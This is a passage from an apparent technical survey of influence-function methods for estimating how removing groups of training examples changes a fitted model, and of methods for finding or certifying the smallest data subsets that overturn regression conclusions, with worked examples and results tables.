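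For two kinds of removal, this produces what Koh and colleagues call a cone constraint. On a plot of Newton estimates against influence estimates, all the points lie between two lines through the origin. The lower line has a slope of 1, so the influence estimate is never too large. The slope of the upper line depends on the case:

| Case | Largest ratio of Newton to influence estimate | If σ = 100λ |
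|---|---|---|
| Removing copies of one example, linear score as target | 1 + σ/λ | 101 |
| Removing any group, self-loss as target | 1 + 3σ/(2λ) + σ²/(2λ²) | 5,151 |

The self-loss bound also has a small error term for the target's third derivatives. Both bounds concern the Newton estimate, so they apply to actual retraining only as far as the Newton step is accurate.

Copies of one example satisfy the constraint because they all push the parameters in the same direction. For m copies the ratio is 1/(1 − mh), where h is the leverage of one copy, which matches the combined-leverage formula for least squares. Self-loss satisfies the constraint because its gradient is the sum of the removed examples' gradients. Every direction then contributes a positive amount, so the contributions cannot cancel even if some directions are stretched more than others. This also explains why influence estimates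 of leave-one-out cross-validation error tend to be too low.

A stronger penalty narrows the cone, and in the experiments it also raised the correlation. But with the weak penalties selected by cross-validation, the cone was very wide, while the actual results followed a tight curve inside it. The constraint therefore allows much worse rankings than Koh and colleagues observed.

### Two counterexamples

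No such constraint holds for the score of an arbitrary test example. Suppose that a group supplies 90% of the curvature for one parameter and 10% for another, and that the influence estimate changes the first parameter by 1 and the second by −2. If the test score is the sum of the two parameters, its estimated change is −1. The Newton step scales the first parameter's change to 10 and the second's only to −2.2, so it predicts that the score changes by 7.8.

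Koh and colleagues built such a case from 120 points in 60 dimensions, drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clusters, and used a very weak penalty. They picked the 120 pairs of points for which the influence estimate and the Newton step pointed in the most different directions, then solved for a test point that made the two predictions as unrelated as possible. For some pairs, the predictions had opposite signs.

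Their other counterexample removes only copies of a single point, so the influence estimate always has the right sign and is never too large. The points lie on two perpendicular axes, at distances from the origin that make the ratio 1/(1 − mh) grow quickly with the number of copies removed on one axis and slowly on the other. Plotting the two estimates against each other gives two separate lines. A group on one line can have a smaller influence estimate but a larger effect than a group on the other, so the overall correlation is low.

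Both counterexamples compare influence estimates with Newton steps rather than with retraining, and Koh and colleagues designed the data to make the estimates fail. The counterexamples show that rankings can fail, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Why real data behave better than the theory guarantees

Koh and colleagues left this question open. They suggested that real datasets may share some property that produces the correlation, and wondered how much depended on the choice of model, data and groups.

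The range of group sizes may partly explain why the estimates still rank the groups in mostly the right order. The largest groups had 100 times as many members as the smallest, and 1,200 of the 1,700 groups were chosen for their extreme influence on a test example. If the estimates vary a hundredfold and the correction factors only threefold, applying the corrections leaves most of the ranking unchanged. Koh and colleagues partly guarded against this by including small groups with high average influence, so that size alone would not determine the ranking.

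Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) explained why the Newton step is much more accurate than the influence estimate, which earlier error bounds were too loose to show. But their error rates cover only the size of the errors, and a ranking also depends on their direction. Their analysis also assumes that the group size and the number of parameters are both well below √n. For Diabetes, √n is 141, while the largest groups had 5,000 members. None of the five datasets meets the condition on parameters. The high rank correlation for large, coherent groups therefore still has no general explanation.

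Summed influence estimates are also unreliable for neural networks. Heo and colleagues tested groups of similar examples on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to the image classifier ResNet-9, and retrained from scratch without each group. The rank correlation between the summed estimates and the actual change in test loss was strong on MNIST but close to zero on the harder combinations. Random variation between training runs could explain some of the failure, but including interactions between examples raised the correlation by as much as 0.67, so assuming additivity caused a large part of it in at least one case.

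## Better estimates for removing a group

Summed influence estimates are inaccurate mainly because they divide the group's gradient by a curvature that still includes the group's own contribution. The Newton step corrects this, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group. Several newer estimators try to recover much of its accuracy with less computation. Some are also additive, which is useful for scoring each example once and then comparing thousands of groups.

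In the formulas below, the group has k members, uᵢ is the influence estimate of the parameter change from removing example i from the training set, and u is the sum of uᵢ over the group.

### Rescaling each member

In 2025, Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed rescaled influence functions, which sum the members' individual Newton steps instead of their influence estimates. In a generalized linear model, each of these steps is the influence estimate divided by 1 minus the example's leverage:

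rescaled estimate = sum of uᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) over the group.

For logistic regression, hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀH(1)⁻¹xᵢ/n, where pᵢ is the predicted probability. Newfluence makes the same correction for single examples. The correction reuses the inverse Hessian of the full data, so the extra computing time was negligible in all of Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments. The estimate for a group is defined as the sum of the estimates for its examples.

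What it leaves out is the interaction between members. In least squares, it corrects for every leverage exactly and treats every cross-leverage as zero. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the resulting gap from the Newton step for any convex loss. For a target function that is linear in the parameters,

gap ≤ k²η(1 + 2C)(τ + Cγδ), provided that k ≤ 1/(2δC).

The constants describe the data:

- C limits leverage, which can be at most 1 − 1/C for any example.
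- δ is the largest cross-leverage between two examples.
- τ is the largest overlap between one example's curvature and another's gradient.
- γ is the length of the largest single gradient, measured relative to the training curvature.
- η is the strongest link between the target and any one example.

The bound can be small even when the model has about as many parameters as examples. Leverage is then high, but C can stay moderate, and in many dimensions the gradients of different examples tend to be nearly perpendicular, which keeps δ and τ small. Near-duplicates are an exception because their cross-leverage is about as large as their leverage. The bound also doesn't apply to the five-point regression, where the highest leverage of 0.8 gives C = 5 and the largest cross-leverage is 0.2, so the condition requires k ≤ 0.5.

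The main experiments used logistic regression with a mild ridge penalty on five datasets. The inputs were word counts for Enron and fixed features from pretrained networks for the other four.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Parameters | Parameters per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | Cat or dog | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Car or truck | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
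| DogFish | Dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Spam or not | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |

Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Like Koh and colleagues, they used both random groups and groups of similar examples. They compared the estimated changes in test predictions, test loss and self-loss with the changes from retraining. In nearly every case, the rescaled estimates agreed with the Newton step and were close to the true effects in size as well as order, while the influence estimates were typically too small.

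Two further tests, with self-loss as the target, varied the size of the dataset and the strength of the penalty. On subsets of the IMDB movie reviews, with 512 parameters and at most 40,000 examples, the influence estimate became less accurate as the subsets shrank, while the rescaled estimate stayed accurate. On DogFish, the influence estimate was accurate only when the penalty was strong.

The correction also matters for finding bad data. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test image with the wrong label to the AutoTruck training set, then estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that image. Influence estimates tended to be too small, and the rescaled estimates were much closer.

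### Why random groups need another factor

Rescaling each member's influence does little when every leverage is tiny, however large the group. Suppose a random 500 numbers are deleted from the 1,000 used to calculate a mean. Each number has a leverage of 0.001, so rescaling multiplies the influence estimate by about 1.001. The correct factor is 2, because the deletion removes half of the curvature. Each cross-leverage is also 0.001, but a group of 500 has almost 125,000 pairs, which together account for nearly all of the missing correction.

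In 2026, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a factor for the size of the group:

doubly rescaled estimate = n/(n − k) × rescaled estimate.

For the 500 numbers, this gives a factor of 2.002, which is slightly too high because both corrections count a member's own curvature. The excess is noticeable when there is little data. For example, deleting the 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2. The rescaled estimate is exactly 2, but the doubly rescaled estimate is 2.67.

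The extra factor costs nothing to compute. It matters only for the size of the estimate or for comparisons between groups of different sizes.

Rubinstein and Hopkins analyze both versions for the same logistic regression with Gaussian inputs that they used to compare the Newton step with the influence estimate. These are upper bounds on the distance from the Newton step, up to constants and powers of log n:

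| Estimate | Random removal, on average | Worst-case removal |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | (kd + k^(3/2)d^(1/2))/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |
| Doubly rescaled | kd/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |

The bounds for the doubly rescaled estimate match the rates of the Newton step's error for both worst-case and random removals, so the two are about equally accurate in both cases. The rescaled estimate matches the Newton step's accuracy only in the worst case, where the Newton step's error is large enough to hide the error from the missing factor. For random removals, the rescaled estimate has an additional error that exceeds the Newton step's by a factor of about √(k/d) when the number of removed examples, k, is much larger than the number of parameters, d. When k = 100d, that factor is 10.

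For random removals, the influence estimate has a relative gap of (k + d)/n. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ corrects for the d/n part, and multiplying by n/(n − k) corrects for the k/n part.

This also explains why the 2025 experiments showed no need for the additional factor. Their datasets had between 0.21 and 1.14 parameters per example, and the groups never exceeded 5% of the data, so n/(n − k) was at most 1.05 and leverage caused most of the error. In the 2026 retraining tests, on simulated data and IMDB, the fraction of data removed was instead large relative to the number of parameters per example, which was only 0.008 in the simulation. In these tests, the doubly rescaled estimate and the Newton step were both substantially more accurate than the influence and rescaled estimates, especially for larger groups.

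Neither factor is enough for a small, coherent group. If a word appears in only ten of a million documents, each with a leverage of 0.1, removing nine of them from a linear regression changes the word's coefficient by 10 times the influence estimate. Rescaling multiplies the estimate by only 1.11, and n/(n − k) is almost exactly 1. An additive estimate can't do better in general, because the right factor for one document depends on how many of the other nine are removed with it.

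### Expanding the weight path to second order

An older approach gives up additivity and adds a second derivative. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, start from a path on which the retained examples gain weight as the group loses it, so that the total stays constant. They expand the fitted parameters along this path in powers of ε, where ε = 0 is ordinary training and ε = −1 removes the group. If B is the average Hessian of the group's members, the expansion gives

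parameter change ≈ n/(n − k) × [u + k/(n − k) × (H(1)⁻¹B − I)u].

Their theorem gives the change at ε = 1, where the group gains weight, as the sum of the first- and second-order coefficients. Deleting the group corresponds to ε = −1, which reverses the sign of the first-order term but not the second-order term, because ε² is still 1.

Keeping only the first term of the expansion gives u multiplied by n/(n − k), the same factor that Rubinstein and Hopkins later added. The next term depends on the difference between the group's curvature and that of the whole dataset. For a large random group, B is close to H(1), so the term nearly vanishes. The term makes the estimated change larger when the group supplies more than its share of curvature in the direction of u, and smaller when the group supplies less. It includes interactions between members because it multiplies every member's curvature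 by every member's gradient. Computing it requires the group's Hessian but no new inverse.

Basu and colleagues tested the second-order estimate on logistic regression. When they removed half of the MNIST training images, its correlation with retraining was more than 55% higher than the first-order estimate's. They also report better correlations for random groups of different sizes in a simulated dataset of 10,000 examples. For deep networks, neither estimate predicted the effects of removing groups well.

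The formula assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small, so the curvature hardly changes as the parameters move. In the ten-outcome logistic regression, with two positives and eight negatives, this assumption removes the whole second-order term. All ten examples have the same curvature, so B equals H(1) and the estimate for removing one positive is −0.556, the same as the Newton step. The true change in log-odds is −0.693. A second-order expansion that kept the third derivative would give −0.648.

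### Expanding the target function instead

Heo and colleagues leave the estimated path alone and correct the target function. If F is the Hessian of the target at the trained parameters, their interaction-aware estimate is

removal effect ≈ ∇f(θ(1))ᵀu + ½uᵀFu.

Expanding uᵀFu turns the correction into a sum over pairs of group members. Each pair of different members a and b contributes uₐᵀFu_b, and each member a also contributes ½uₐᵀFuₐ. The estimate for a group is therefore not the sum of the estimates for its members, but computing it takes only one multiplication by F per group and no new inverse of the training Hessian.

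In binary logistic regression, the contribution of a pair is

uₐᵀFu_b = (pₐ − yₐ)(p_b − y_b) × xₐᵀMx_b/n²,

where M = H(1)⁻¹FH(1)⁻¹ and the labels y are 0 or 1. The difference p − y is negative for a positive example and positive for a negative one. If two examples have similar inputs, so that xₐᵀMx_b is positive, the contribution is positive when their labels agree and negative when they differ. For a test loss, a positive contribution means that removing both examples raises the loss by more than the two separate estimates suggest, or lowers it by less. A similar formula holds for deep classifiers, with the inputs replaced by the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters.

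The correction matters most when the linear estimate is close to zero. Suppose the target in the four-number example is half the squared distance from the fitted mean to a test value of 4. The fitted mean is also 4, so the target's gradient is zero, and the linear estimate is zero for every deletion. Deleting the 10 raises the target by 2. The interaction-aware estimate is ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, which is still too small because the influence estimate of the mean's shift is 1.5 instead of 2.

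Heo and colleagues' six retraining comparisons used these groups:

| Data | Model | Examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 400 |
| MNIST | MLP | 400 |
| FashionMNIST | MLP | 400 |
| Concrete | MLP | 100 |
| Parkinsons | MLP | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 400 |

For each of the six combinations, they built 50 groups, each consisting of a random training example and the examples for which the model's predictions were most similar. They then compared estimates of how removing each group would affect the average test loss. The interaction-aware estimate had the highest Spearman correlation of any method in all six combinations, exceeding the additive estimate's by up to 0.67. All groups within a comparison had the same number of members, so differences in group size could not have produced the correlations. But the comparison did not test whether the estimated changes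 were the right size.

The choice of target may explain part of the improvement. Training brings the average loss on data like the training data close to a minimum, where its gradient is small, so the linear term may also be small. The gradient of the loss on a single test example is often larger, so the correction could matter less there.

Heo and colleagues also tried Basu and colleagues' correction. It was unstable by itself, and adding it to the interaction-aware estimate either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially. They attribute this to the fact that a neural network's fitted parameters need not change smoothly with the examples' weights. The second derivative of the parameters with respect to those weights can then be meaningless, even though the test loss is still a smooth function of the parameters.

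Accounting for interactions added little computing time, even for a language model. Selecting the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B took about 31 GPU-hours with either the additive or the interaction-aware method, and the interaction-aware method took about 50 seconds longer per task.

### Reweighting parts of a group

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues) returns to the path and approximates the Newton step without computing a new inverse. The method clusters the group's members by gradient similarity and sums the influence estimates within each cluster, so that the cluster sums add up to u. It then scales each sum by its own multiplier, chosen to account for the group's curvature.

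To find the multipliers, it minimizes a quadratic function of the parameter change v:

½vᵀGv − gᵀv − ½vᵀG_S v.

G is the damped Gauss–Newton matrix of the training data, G_S is the part of it that comes from the group, and g is the sum of the group's gradients divided by n. Without the last term, the minimum is at the ordinary influence estimate. With the last term, if v can take any value, the minimum is at (G − G_S)⁻¹g, a damped Newton step. The method restricts v to combinations of the cluster estimates, so with two clusters it solves for two numbers instead of inverting a large matrix.

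With one cluster, the method multiplies u by 1/(1 − s), where s is the group's share of the curvature in the direction of u. This can correct the length of the estimated change but not its direction. In the earlier example, the group supplies 90% of the curvature for one parameter and 10% for another. Suppose u is 1 for the first parameter and −2 for the second. If the total curvature is the same for both, s is 0.26 and the single multiplier is 1.35. A test score equal to the sum of the parameters then has an estimated change of −1.35, whereas the Newton step gives 7.8. Two clusters, one for each parameter, would have multipliers of 10 and 1.11 and reproduce the Newton step, but real clusters rarely separate the directions this neatly.

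Choi and colleagues tested random groups and predicted the change in loss on 100 test examples for each model. One cluster already gave a higher R² than the additive estimate on all three models, and a second cluster raised the median further:

| Model | Share removed | R², one cluster | R², two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Dogfish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| MLP, MNIST | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
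| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

These scores measure agreement with the PBRF, not with retraining, and the two can give very different results for the two neural networks. Random groups are also the easiest kind to correct, and the fixed factor n/(n − k) might achieve much of what one cluster does here. The method could help more on coherent groups, where the right multiplier can differ sharply between directions.

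The clusters reflected real differences within the groups. In one MNIST group, the two clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several digits. Across 100 groups, the two clusters' effects on the loss for the ten digits were mostly unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03.

Two shortcuts speed up the computation with little loss of accuracy. Clustering the gradients by ordinary distance, without weighting by curvature, cut the clustering time for a 1% MNIST group from 59.4 seconds to 0.28. Measuring each cluster's curvature only on its own members cut the time for that step from 0.19 seconds to 0.10 for a 10% group, and left R² within 0.001 of the values above. But every new group still needs its own clusters and multipliers, so the estimate is not additive.

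### Clustering for speed

*Clustered Influence Functions* (Badó and Fenech, 2026) has a similar name but uses clusters for a different purpose, which is to speed up the ordinary additive estimate when someone asks about many groups. The method clusters the gradients of the whole training set once, multiplies each cluster's average gradient by the inverse curvature, and stores the results. The estimate for a group is then the sum of the stored results, each multiplied by the number of group members in that cluster. Later queries take milliseconds, according to the summary of the paper.

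The approximation adds two errors to those of the influence estimate. Members of a cluster receive the same score even if their gradients differ, which more clusters can reduce, and the solver computes each stored result only approximately. For 150 groups from CIFAR-10, Badó and Fenech report these times and rank correlations:

| Network | Separate solves | Clustered | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
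| LeNet | 32.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | 63.3 hours | 5.4 hours | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.0 hours | 5.4 hours | 0.75 |

With 50 clusters, the correlation for ResNet-18 rose to 0.94. Even with perfect clusters, the method would only reproduce the additive estimate, errors included.

### The estimators on five points

The five-point regression has an exact answer for every group, so it can separate these corrections. The target is the slope. One test removes the fourth and fifth points, and the other removes every point except the fourth:

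| Estimate | Fourth and fifth removed | All but the fourth removed |
|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | −0.105 | 0.065 |
| Rescaled | −0.268 | −0.089 |
| Doubly rescaled | −0.447 | −0.447 |
| Second-order path | −0.306 | 0.569 |
| Interaction-aware | −0.105 | 0.065 |
| Reweighted clusters, no damping | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Newton step | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Removal effect | −0.7 | 1.3 |

The doubly rescaled estimate is the best additive one for the pair, though it recovers less than two thirds of the change. For the larger group, rescaling each member gives an estimate with the wrong sign, which the factor n/(n − k) = 5 then magnifies. (The two values of −0.447 agree by coincidence.) The second-order path has the right sign both times because it includes the group's combined curvature, but it omits too many terms of a slowly converging series. Reweighting is exact here only because the model has a single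 parameter, so a multiplier is enough to correct the influence estimate.

The interaction-aware correction is zero in both tests. The slope is a linear target, so F is zero and the entire error comes from the path. A curved target makes the correction nonzero but does not fix the error. For the loss ½(θ − 1)² on a test point at (1, 1), removing the pair lowers the loss by 0.245. The linear estimate of this drop is 0.074, and the interaction-aware estimate is slightly worse, at 0.068. The correction depends on the square of the estimated parameter change, which is only 15% of the true change, so the correction is about 2% of the size it should be.

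## Finding the small set whose removal changes the result most

The discussion so far assumes that the group to remove is already known. It is harder to find, among all sets of k examples, the one whose removal would change a chosen result most. Economists want to find this set because a conclusion that depends on a handful of households may not hold elsewhere. The same search can show how few training examples a model's prediction depends on.

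Trying every set is impractical. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) calculate in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that 400 observations contain about a billion sets of four. At one second per analysis, checking them all would take 33 years.

### Turning the search into a sort

Additivity makes the search easy. If a set's effect is the sum of its members' scores, the best set of k consists of the k examples with the highest scores. Broderick, Giordano and Meager call their version the approximate maximum influence perturbation (AMIP):

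1. Run the analysis on all the data, and decide what change in the target function would overturn the conclusion.
2. Compute the influence estimate of deleting each observation.
3. Sort the observations by how far their deletion should move the target in that direction.
4. Add up the estimates from the top until they reach the required change, or until the set reaches a size limit such as 1% of the data.
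5. Refit without that set.

The target can be a coefficient, to see whether removing the examples changes its sign, or one end of its confidence interval, to see whether the coefficient stays statistically significant. The method works for any estimator that solves a set of smooth equations.

Sorting also favors the sets for which the linear estimate is least reliable. The examples at the top of the list all push the target the same way, while the effects of examples in a random group partly cancel. Removing the top examples therefore moves the parameters further and can remove much more of the curvature in the direction they move.

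Broderick and colleagues prove an error bound that holds for every set containing at most a fraction α of the data. For small enough α, the error is at most a constant times α, while the bound on the change shrinks only in proportion to √α. They don't expect the constants to be useful in practice, and "small enough" may mean less than 1/n, in which case the bound would not cover even one deletion.

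### Economic studies that depend on a few observations

Broderick and colleagues applied AMIP to several well-known studies. These include trials of small loans (microcredit), a lottery in Oregon for access to Medicaid (public health insurance), and a Mexican program that gave cash to poor households. The table gives the number of observations they removed to reverse an estimate's sign, and to get a statistically significant result with the opposite sign:

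| Estimated effect | Original estimate (standard error) | Sign reversed | Significant reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit on profit, Mexico | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Microcredit on profit, Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 (0.81%) | 58 (5.21%) |
| Medicaid on not being in poor health | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 (0.66%) | 219 (0.94%) |
| Cash on poor households' consumption | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) | 986 (9.37%) |
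| Cash on non-poor neighbors' consumption | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | Not reached with 92 (2.16%) |

Refitting confirmed every change in the table except the last, where the sign reversed but the result was not significant.

Removing the household that determines the sign in Mexico would raise the effect by 4.95, to 0.40, according to the influence estimate. Refitting without that household also gave 0.40. The estimate was this accurate because the household had an unusual profit but ordinary inputs. The regression only compares the average profits of a treatment group and a control group, so a household's leverage is 1 divided by the size of its group, and this leverage is tiny in a study of 16,561 households.

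A result can have a small standard error and still be sensitive to removing a small set of examples. Standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the effect of removing the most influential 1% of the data does not shrink as n grows. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, removing that 1% moves the estimate by about 0.027√n standard errors, which is 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 observations and 27 with a million. Even a correctly specified model without outliers can therefore fail the test if the effect is small relative to the noise in the data.

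Sensitivity to a single observation needs another explanation. With 16,561 normally distributed scores, deleting the most influential household would typically move the estimate by about 0.03 standard errors, but in Mexico it moved by 0.84. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) attributes such cases to correlated observations or to outcomes with heavy tails, meaning many extreme values. In a study of national growth figures, for instance, the influential observations came from only a few countries and years. With robust regression, which limits the influence of extreme values, reversing a sign in the cash-transfer results took roughly two to six times as many removals. But trimming outliers isn't always enough, since the estimate for non-poor households was still sensitive after the original cash-transfer researchers had dropped households with very high consumption.

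### What a successful or failed search proves

If refitting without the set reverses the conclusion, that proves the set can overturn it, even if a crude method found the set. The set's size is then an upper limit on the number of removals needed. A failed search doesn't prove that the conclusion is robust, because a smaller or better set may exist.

Published studies have overstated how much data must be removed to reverse their results. A study of incarceration in the American South used AMIP to report that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found a set of less than 6% that reversed it. For a study of national growth figures, the reported minimum was 5%, and they found a set of about 3%.

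The predicted change can even have the wrong sign. Broderick and colleagues fitted a model to all seven microcredit trials and measured how much the effect on positive profits varied between countries, using the logarithm of a standard deviation. They predicted that removing a chosen 0.5% of observations would lower this value from −3.1 to −5.0, but it rose to −1.6. Linear estimates are often poor near the edge of a parameter's allowed range, and a standard deviation cannot fall below zero. Its logarithm has no such limit, but the estimate was still wrong.

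Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for realistic datasets in which AMIP misses a set of at most about 1% that reverses a regression coefficient. They compared its prediction with two refits, one without the set AMIP chose and one without a set that does reverse the sign:

| Data | Most removals allowed | Coefficient on all data | AMIP prediction | Refit without AMIP's set | Refit without a better set |
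|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Simulated, two subpopulations | 10 of 1,010 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.99 |
| Activity of two genes in mouse cells | 656 of 65,539 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.36 | −0.003 |
| House price and pool area | 3 of 340 | 208 | 68 | 40 | −7 |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of about 130 | −0.69 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

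In the sparrow data, AMIP selected the right bird but predicted no change of sign, so the reversal appeared only after refitting. In the other four cases, refitting did not help because AMIP had selected the wrong set. For the mouse cells, removing the 656 points AMIP selected did not reverse the sign, although removing 172 better-chosen points did.

The distant outlier is an extreme version of the high-leverage point in the five-point regression. A thousand points follow a downward trend, and one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) pulls the fitted line up through itself, so its influence score is almost zero and AMIP selects an ordinary point. Hu and colleagues prove that if leverages are unequal, influence estimates can pick the wrong example for some choice of labels and test point. Correcting each score for leverage fixes the search for a single point, but not for sets.

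### Two outliers that hide each other

Masking can occur with just two outliers. Suppose a line through the origin is fitted to four points at (1, −1) and two outliers at (10, 10) and (10, 11). The slope is 1.01. Without the outliers it would be −1, but the scores for single points do not reveal this:

| Removed | Influence estimate | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four points at (1, −1) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
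| (10, 10) | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| (10, 11) | −0.044 | −0.087 |
| Both outliers | −0.039 | −2.010 |

If only one outlier is removed, the other keeps the slope near 1. Removing (10, 10) alone even raises the slope, so sorting by either column to find the pair that lowers it most removes only (10, 11) and leaves a slope of 0.92.

Moving the outliers further out makes the masking worse. Huang and colleagues prove that for two outliers at (λ, λ) and (λ, λ + c), the sum of the exact effects of removing each one alone tends to zero as λ grows. Removing both lowers the fitted slope by an amount that tends to 1 minus the slope of the remaining data, which is 2 in this example.

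### Removing one example at a time

Adaptive greedy selection removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates every effect and repeats. Here it first removes (10, 11). After that, removing (10, 10) would lower the slope by 1.92, so the method selects it next.

Recalculating also helps when effects cancel. An earlier example fitted a line with an intercept to heights 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and predicted 0.6 at x = 0.5. Suppose we want to raise this prediction as much as possible by removing two points. Sorting by exact single effects selects the two ends, and removing them raises the prediction by 0.4. Greedy selection also removes the right end first, but removing the left end would then lower the prediction. It removes the point at x = 1 instead, although removing that point alone from the full data would lower the prediction by 0.14. The total rise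 is 0.82, the largest for any pair.

Hu and colleagues prove that greedy selection finds the best pair in a class of regressions with this kind of cancellation, provided the pair includes the most influential single example. Without that condition, greedy selection can remove the wrong example at the first step, and it never puts an example back to correct the mistake.

Duplicates can cause this failure. Take the five-point regression with a second copy of (4, 7), which has a slope of 1.722. These sets lower the slope most:

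| Number removed | Best set | Fall in slope | Fall with greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 2 | Both copies of (4, 7) | 0.222 | 0.091 |
| 3 | (1, 3) and both copies of (4, 7) | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Greedy selection removes (1, 3) first, so it can't find the best pair, but it matches the best result with three removals. Huang and colleagues argue that this difference matters little when checking a study, since a researcher should be about as worried if three observations decide the result as if two do. In every dataset in their table, greedy selection using the exact effect of each single removal found a set that reversed the sign. They could construct cases where it failed, but found no realistic ones.

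Greedy selection is slower because it fits the model repeatedly. In a simulated regression with 75,000 examples and 50 inputs, it took 76 seconds, while AMIP took 0.03 seconds. Repeated fitting takes much more computation for neural networks. Hu and colleagues averaged over five training runs to reduce noise, so removing k examples one at a time would require 5 × k runs. They used approximations and other shortcuts to reduce the computation. In their tests on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small network trained on MNIST, the sets chosen by greedy selection had larger average effects than those chosen by one-pass sorting at every set size.

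If the target is the training loss, whose gradient is zero at the trained parameters, influence estimates give neither method a starting point.

For some regressions, an exact search is also fast. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) covers effects that can be written as a ratio of two sums over the examples, such as the slope of a line through the origin, which is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². The slope falls below a value t exactly when the sum of x(y − tx) over the retained examples is negative. So for a given t, the best examples to remove to lower the slope are those with the largest x(y − tx). Refitting without them gives a new t, and the process repeats until the set stops changing.

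With the duplicates above and k = 2, the method starts from t = 1.722, where (1, 3) and one copy of (4, 7) have the highest scores. Removing them gives t = 1.632. Each copy of (4, 7) then scores 1.89 and (1, 3) scores 1.37, so the method switches to both copies and finds the best pair. Unlike greedy selection, it can drop an earlier choice. The paper also finds that on real data the best set of one size often isn't contained in the best set of the next size. If the regression has other inputs, the method first subtracts what they explain and treats the remainder as fixed, although removing examples would normally change it.

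### Proving that no small set exists

Showing that a conclusion is robust requires an upper bound on the effect of removing any set of k examples, including sets that no search has found. This is easy in a few cases, such as a regression with a single yes-or-no treatment, where the coefficient is the difference between two averages. Removing the highest outcomes from the treated group and the lowest from the control group always lowers it most, so a program only has to try each way of dividing k removals between the groups. Freund and Hopkins used this to find the exact minimum for all seven microcredit trials, and in several cases it was smaller than AMIP's answer.

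Finding this set is much harder for general linear regression. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) allow fractional weights and bound how much weight must be removed to bring a coefficient to zero. They divide the possible values of the other coefficients into regions and solve a linear program in each to get a lower bound on the weight removed. The smallest of these bounds holds for the whole problem. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the method gave no useful bounds for more than three parameters. They also prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that the worst-case running time of any exact algorithm grows at least like n to a power proportional to d, where n is the number of examples and d the number of parameters.

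Freund and Hopkins avoid the regions by using eigenvalues to bound the total gradient and total curvature of any small set of examples. On 1,000 simulated examples with four inputs, their method proved that reversing a coefficient's sign would require removing at least 10% of the data, where earlier methods could prove nothing. It gave no improvement on real datasets.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, start from the influence estimate instead. They write the exact effect of removing a set as its summed influence estimate plus a correction for the lost curvature. Sorting gives the exact maximum of the sum, so only the correction needs a bound. After rescaling the inputs so that the total curvature is 1 in every direction,

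largest effect ≤ largest summed influence + PQ/(1 − R).

P limits the length of the total gradient of any k examples, Q limits how much of their curvature involves the coefficient of interest, and R limits the share of curvature they supply in any direction. The bound goes to infinity as R approaches 1, as the leverage formula does. All three limits come from sorting products between pairs of examples, so the running time grows roughly as n² rather than exponentially in d.

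This bound fails with categories such as country or year. Removing every observation from one country leaves no curvature for that country's coefficient, so R reaches 1 even if the coefficient of interest barely changes. A second version of the algorithm first subtracts each category's average and tracks how removals change those averages. It then accounts for every way of dividing the k removals among the categories.

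Rubinstein and Hopkins applied this version to 14 regressions. Here are four of their results, with the number of removals that reverse the sign according to AMIP and greedy selection, and the number below which they prove it impossible:

| Regression | Observations | AMIP | Greedy | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political freedom and reported growth | 3,895 | 136 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
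| Cash transfers, poor households, first period | 10,781 | 225 | 224 | 119 |
| Medicaid and days of good mental health | 21,601 | 118 | 118 | 31 |

For non-poor households, the minimum is exactly five. For the growth study, it is between 29 and 110 (0.7% to 2.8% of the data). This gap doesn't show whether the search missed a smaller set or the bound on the correction is too loose.

In theory, the gap closes when the inputs have light tails and the labels follow a linear model with normal noise. The upper and lower bounds from the version without categories then differ by a relative amount of about (d + k√d)/n, up to logarithmic factors, provided k is well below both n/√d and n²/d². All these certificates depend on the constant curvature of squared loss, and Rubinstein and Hopkins leave logistic regression for future work.

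## Differentiating a whole training run and retraining to check

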